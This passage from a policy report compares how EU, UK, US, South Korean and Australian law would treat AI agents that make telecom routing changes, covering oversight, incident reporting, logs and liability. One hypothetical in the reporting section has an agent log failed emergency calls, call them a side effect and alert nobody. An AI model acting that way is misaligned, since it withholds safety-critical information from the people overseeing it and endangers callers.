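However, the position on fault repair is open to challenge. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that AI can count as a safety component either because its purpose is to provide safety or because its failure would endanger people or property. An agent that can block emergency calls seems to meet the second definition. But the guidelines' chapter on infrastructure lists only protective functions, and Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* discusses the second definition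 only for AI in regulated products, such as machinery or medical devices.

The guidelines' examples add to the doubt. They classify a system that controls traffic lights as high-risk, partly because a malfunction could obstruct ambulances. A routing agent that stops people from calling an ambulance could cause similar harm. Under the guidelines' reasoning, the two systems differ because the traffic system also prevents collisions. A court could accept this distinction or decide that it ignores half of the Act's definition.

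An agent would still be classed as high-risk if an engineer had to approve each change, because the European Commission treats human oversight as a duty that follows from high-risk status. Dividing a job among several agents wouldn't avoid that status either, because under the guidelines linked agents count as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. Exemptions exist for narrow or preparatory tasks that pose no significant risk.

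According to Paul, Weiss, a general agent platform may fall under the stricter rules unless its supplier's documentation, marketing and contracts all exclude high-risk uses. A supplier could therefore forbid the use of its agent for safety functions, and an operator that ignored the restriction would bear more of the responsibility.

### What high-risk status would add

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but amendments that came into force on 27 July postponed them, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. For critical infrastructure, the new date is 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI built into regulated products, it is 2 August 2028. A system on the market before its date is generally exempt unless its design later changes significantly.

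One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one of the planned standards for high-risk AI, on quality management, had appeared by then. The others were still in development.

If a network agent did qualify, its provider and the operator would have these main duties:

| Duty | What it would mean for a network agent |
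|---|---|
| Risk management and testing | The provider identifies foreseeable harms and tests the agent before selling it or putting it into use |
| Logging | The agent records events automatically, and the operator keeps the logs under its control for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Trained people can interpret the agent's output, override it and stop it safely |
| Accuracy and robustness | The agent performs consistently and resists errors, faults and attempts to manipulate its data |

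An operator that builds its own agent is both its provider and its user, so it has both sets of duties.

The Act mentions automation bias, but it does not require a person to approve each action. Oversight has to match the system's risk, autonomy and setting, so an operator could comply by having engineers watch a high-risk agent, with the power to stop it, while it makes some changes by itself.

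EU product safety law already covers the radio equipment in base stations. AI built into that equipment could also be high-risk under the Act if it is a safety component and an outside body must check the product. An agent that sends commands from a separate management system is less likely to fall under this rule.

### South Korea: an AI law that leaves out telecoms

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its strictest category is "high-impact" AI, which includes systems used in energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear facilities and transport. Phone networks are not on the list, although the government can add areas by decree. Providers of high-impact AI must manage risks, arrange human supervision, explain results where technically possible and keep records of their safety measures.

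South Korea treats human involvement differently from the European guidelines, under which adding a human decision does not change the category. When the Korean law took effect, officials indicated that few existing services would count as high-impact, because a person still makes the final decision in most of them. Their main example of one that would count was a highly automated vehicle. If South Korea later added telecoms to its list, operators could have a legal reason to keep engineers making the final decisions, even where their reviews had become a formality.

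Penalties are also much smaller under the Korean law than under the EU's. The maximum Korean fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. Breaking the EU's high-risk rules can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

In October 2021, the South Korean operator KT had a nationwide outage of about 89 minutes after a contractor left one command out of a routing script. The work was approved for the early morning, but the contractor did it during the day with no KT manager present. The government then announced measures to have operators simulate such changes beforehand and block work that did not follow the approved plan. These measures apply to the change itself, so they would also cover an agent doing the contractor's work.

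### American and allied guidance

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU AI Act, and federal guidance on AI in infrastructure is voluntary. In November 2024, the Department of Homeland Security published a framework that divides responsibility among cloud companies, AI developers, infrastructure operators, governments and civil society. It recommends that infrastructure operators keep people meaningfully involved in decisions that could cause harm and monitor how AI performs. A 2025 Montana law requires a risk management policy when certain AI systems control critical infrastructure, but its definitions may not cover an agent that changes network routes.

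In December 2025, American security agencies issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. Operational technology controls physical processes, such as pumping water or distributing electricity. The guidance advises operators to keep people responsible for safety decisions, test AI before using it in live systems, and make sure equipment can return to a safe state if the AI fails. It also warns against relying on language models for safety decisions.

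This advice on language models is stronger than anything in the telecom laws described above, but it is not binding and only partly applies to phone networks. A factory can often stop a machine safely, but stopping a phone network is seldom safe because it also cuts off emergency calls.

Australia has voluntary guidance for companies that adopt AI. In its December 2025 national AI plan, the government chose to rely mainly on existing laws instead of introducing the mandatory rules for high-risk AI it had proposed earlier.

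### One faulty change in five jurisdictions

Suppose an agent makes a faulty routing change at 2 a.m. that its policy allows. Phones still show a signal, but emergency calls fail across a region with 40,000 customers. Staff discover the problem at 3 a.m. and restore service at 5 a.m. The outage lasts 180 minutes, so it totals 7.2 million user-minutes (40,000 × 180), well above the FCC's threshold.

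In every jurisdiction, the operator must file the reports, even if a supplier built or runs the agent. The American and Australian entries in this table reflect rules as of the end of 2025.

| Jurisdiction | First report | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU | National response team or regulator, by 3 a.m. the next day | Notification within 72 hours of discovery; final report within a month of the notification |
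| UK | Ofcom, as soon as reasonably practicable; by about 6 a.m. under its guidance on urgent incidents | Further details and, if Ofcom investigates, formal requests for information |
| US | 911 centres by 3:30 a.m.; FCC by 5 a.m. | Initial report within three days; final report within 30 days |
| Australia | ACMA and emergency services, in real time | Updates to customers in a major outage; welfare checks on people whose calls failed |
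| South Korea | Science ministry, without delay | Details of the cause, emergency measures and recovery plan |

The American deadlines are the most useful during the outage, because a warning at 3:30 a.m. gives 911 centres 90 minutes to tell people about other ways to reach them. An EU operator could report long after service had returned and still meet its first deadline, though national rules may require faster reports. NIS2 also requires operators to inform affected customers without undue delay where appropriate.

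Most of these deadlines run from the time the operator discovers the incident, which gives operators with poor monitoring an unintended advantage. If an operator doesn't know that emergency calls are failing, the EU's 24-hour period doesn't begin, although the regulator may later penalise the operator for inadequate monitoring.

Agents make it harder to establish when an operator became aware of a failure. Suppose the agent's log shows at 2:05 a.m. that emergency calls are failing, but the agent classifies this as a side effect of the change and alerts nobody. The operator could argue that it became aware at 3 a.m., when a person noticed. A regulator could reply that the operator had the information 55 minutes earlier and had put the agent in charge of acting on it. None of these reporting rules settles whether information in an agent's log counts as the operator's awareness. An operator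 can avoid the dispute by having conventional software alert a person whenever emergency calls fail.

After December 2027, the agent's provider might also have to report a "serious incident" if the agent were high-risk under the AI Act. The deadline would be two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, and 15 days in most other cases. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* notes that the Act has provisions to reduce overlap when another EU law already requires a report on the same event.

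### Records and responsibility

Each final report has to explain the cause, which an agent makes harder to reconstruct. Running the language model again may not reproduce the mistake, because its choices vary between runs. Investigators would need the agent's instructions, the measurements it read, the exact model version, its commands, the results of any checks, and the name of the person who approved its policy. A supplier may hold some of these records, so the operator needs a contract that gives it access.

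Telecom rules require operators to keep only some records of an agent's activity. The UK regulations require operators to monitor access to the most important network functions and keep the records for at least 13 months. NIS2 sets no specific period for keeping an agent's logs, and the FCC's outage rules don't require a record of its reasoning. The AI Act would require operators to keep the logs for at least six months if the agent were classified as high-risk.

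Legal responsibility lies mainly with the operator in all five jurisdictions:

- In the EU, a regulator can fine the operator, and managers can be liable for failing in their duties under NIS2. A new product liability directive also covers software, including AI, for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a defective agent could claim against its manufacturer without proving negligence, but would still have to show that the defect caused the injury.
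- In the UK, Ofcom can fine the operator. People harmed by a breach of the security duties can also sue, if Ofcom consents.
- In the US, the FCC can seek a penalty or a settlement. Lawsuits over failed 911 calls are difficult, because federal law gives mobile operators at least the protection that state law gives landline companies.
- In Australia, ACMA can take the operator to court for civil penalties, as it has done over the 2025 Optus outage.
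- In South Korea, the ministry can order improvements. The main operators also changed their contracts after the KT outage, so that customers can claim compensation after two hours without service instead of three.

An operator may be able to recover money from the agent's supplier if their contract allows it, but the operator still has its duty to the public. ACMA sued Optus even though Nokia engineers carried out the 2025 Optus upgrade.

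The operator remains responsible for a failure even if an engineer approved the agent's change, although the approval could affect the penalty. European and British law both require "appropriate and proportionate" measures, so a regulator would ask what the operator did to prevent the failure. A careful review, a successful test and automatic limits would count in the operator's favour. Approval from an engineer who approved 80 changes that night might count against it, because the log would show that no proper review took place.

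### Is approval, testing or disclosure compulsory?

The UK's 2022 regulations come closest to requiring human approval. They define "security critical functions" as those whose operation is likely to have a material impact on the whole network or a large part of it. Before a significant or manual change to one of these functions, one authorised person must propose the change and another responsible person must approve it. Like the other measures, this requirement applies so far as it is appropriate and proportionate.

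Core routing would normally be a security critical function. An agent is not a person, so an operator that let one make a significant routing change alone could have trouble showing that it complied. The operator might argue that two people had approved the policy in advance, or that the change wasn't significant. The regulations were written before such agents existed, and Ofcom has not tested either argument in a published case. An operator could much more easily defend letting an agent make minor radio adjustments.

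The rule also applies to changes made by conventional software. It therefore provides a stronger check on an agent that reroutes a core network than the EU AI Act, which doesn't require approval of individual actions even for high-risk systems. None of the other telecom laws described here requires a person to approve each network change.

Requirements for prior testing are more common but less exact, leaving operators to decide how realistic a test should be and which changes need one. The AI Act would require testing of high-risk systems before release. British operators have to test their networks' security at appropriate intervals, and under the revised code they are to check what automation produces. KT's outage led the Korean government to favour simulation before risky work.

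No rule described here requires an operator to tell customers that an agent runs part of its network. An operator's report to regulators on the faulty routing change has to identify the cause, but the operator could correctly write "configuration error" without saying who or what made the error. Regulators can ask follow-up questions, but they may not know to ask whether an agent was involved.

### Should agents have rules of their own?

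The UK government's *Proposals to update the Telecommunications Security Code of Practice 2022* (2026) reports that when it consulted British operators and suppliers on the revised code, some found the single formal measure on automation too vague to monitor or enforce. Others feared that Ofcom would classify ordinary tools as critical without good reason. The government added no further measures, preferring to let each operator apply the guidance to suit its network.

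Flexible requirements have a practical advantage, because a detailed rule can be wrong. In the same consultation, the government proposed that operators restart network equipment at least once a month to remove hidden malware. Respondents warned that restarting so much equipment so often could cause outages. The government replaced the monthly target with periodic restarts during routine updates, where feasible. A detailed rule about language models could also go out of date quickly, since suppliers replace the models every few months.

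A law written only for agents would also leave out other causes of outages. Conventional automation caused the AWS outage, and engineers caused most of the phone outages described earlier. If only agents needed a safety test, an operator could avoid it by having the model write a script and running the script instead, with the same risk to customers.

Much of the force of outcome-based duties comes too late, after people have been harmed. Optus had paid penalties for failed emergency calls in 2023, yet emergency calls failed again in 2025. A fine also gives an operator little guidance on which safeguards to buy. Large operators can work that out with their own experts, but smaller ones may adopt whatever their supplier recommends.

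Regulators could reduce this problem without writing rules about AI by requiring a test emergency call in each affected region after any change to call routing, whether a person or an agent made the change. At Optus, such a test could have revealed the failure within minutes. The rule would specify what the operator has to check without referring to the technology, so a new model would not make it obsolete. However, a few test calls may miss a fault that affects only some phones, and operators would have to coordinate the calls with emergency centres to avoid overloading them.

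The best reason for a rule that mentions agents is to make operators disclose how many network changes agents and engineers each make, what kind they are, and which ones fail. Without this information, regulators can't tell whether agents cause more harm than the people they replace. Outage counts alone would be misleading. Suppose agents make 900,000 changes in a year and cause 40 outages, while engineers make 100,000 changes and cause 60. Agents would be responsible for 40% of outages but would cause only about 4.4 per 100,000 changes, compared with 60 for engineers. If agents handled only simple changes, even these rates would make them look safer relative to engineers than they are.

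Collecting this information would cost operators some money, but most of it should already be in their logs. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology estimates that all the changes in the revised British code together would cost each operator £1.9 million to £3.2 million at first and up to about £445,000 a year afterwards, which it calls minor for the industry. Adding an agent's role to outage reports would probably cost far less if the logs already distinguish the agent's commands from others.

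Requiring engineers to approve every agent action is harder to justify, because it would lead to approval fatigue. The British two-person rule avoids much of this fatigue by covering only significant or manual changes to critical functions. How useful the rule is in a network run by agents will depend on how Ofcom defines "significant" and on whether the second person has enough time and information to refuse a change.
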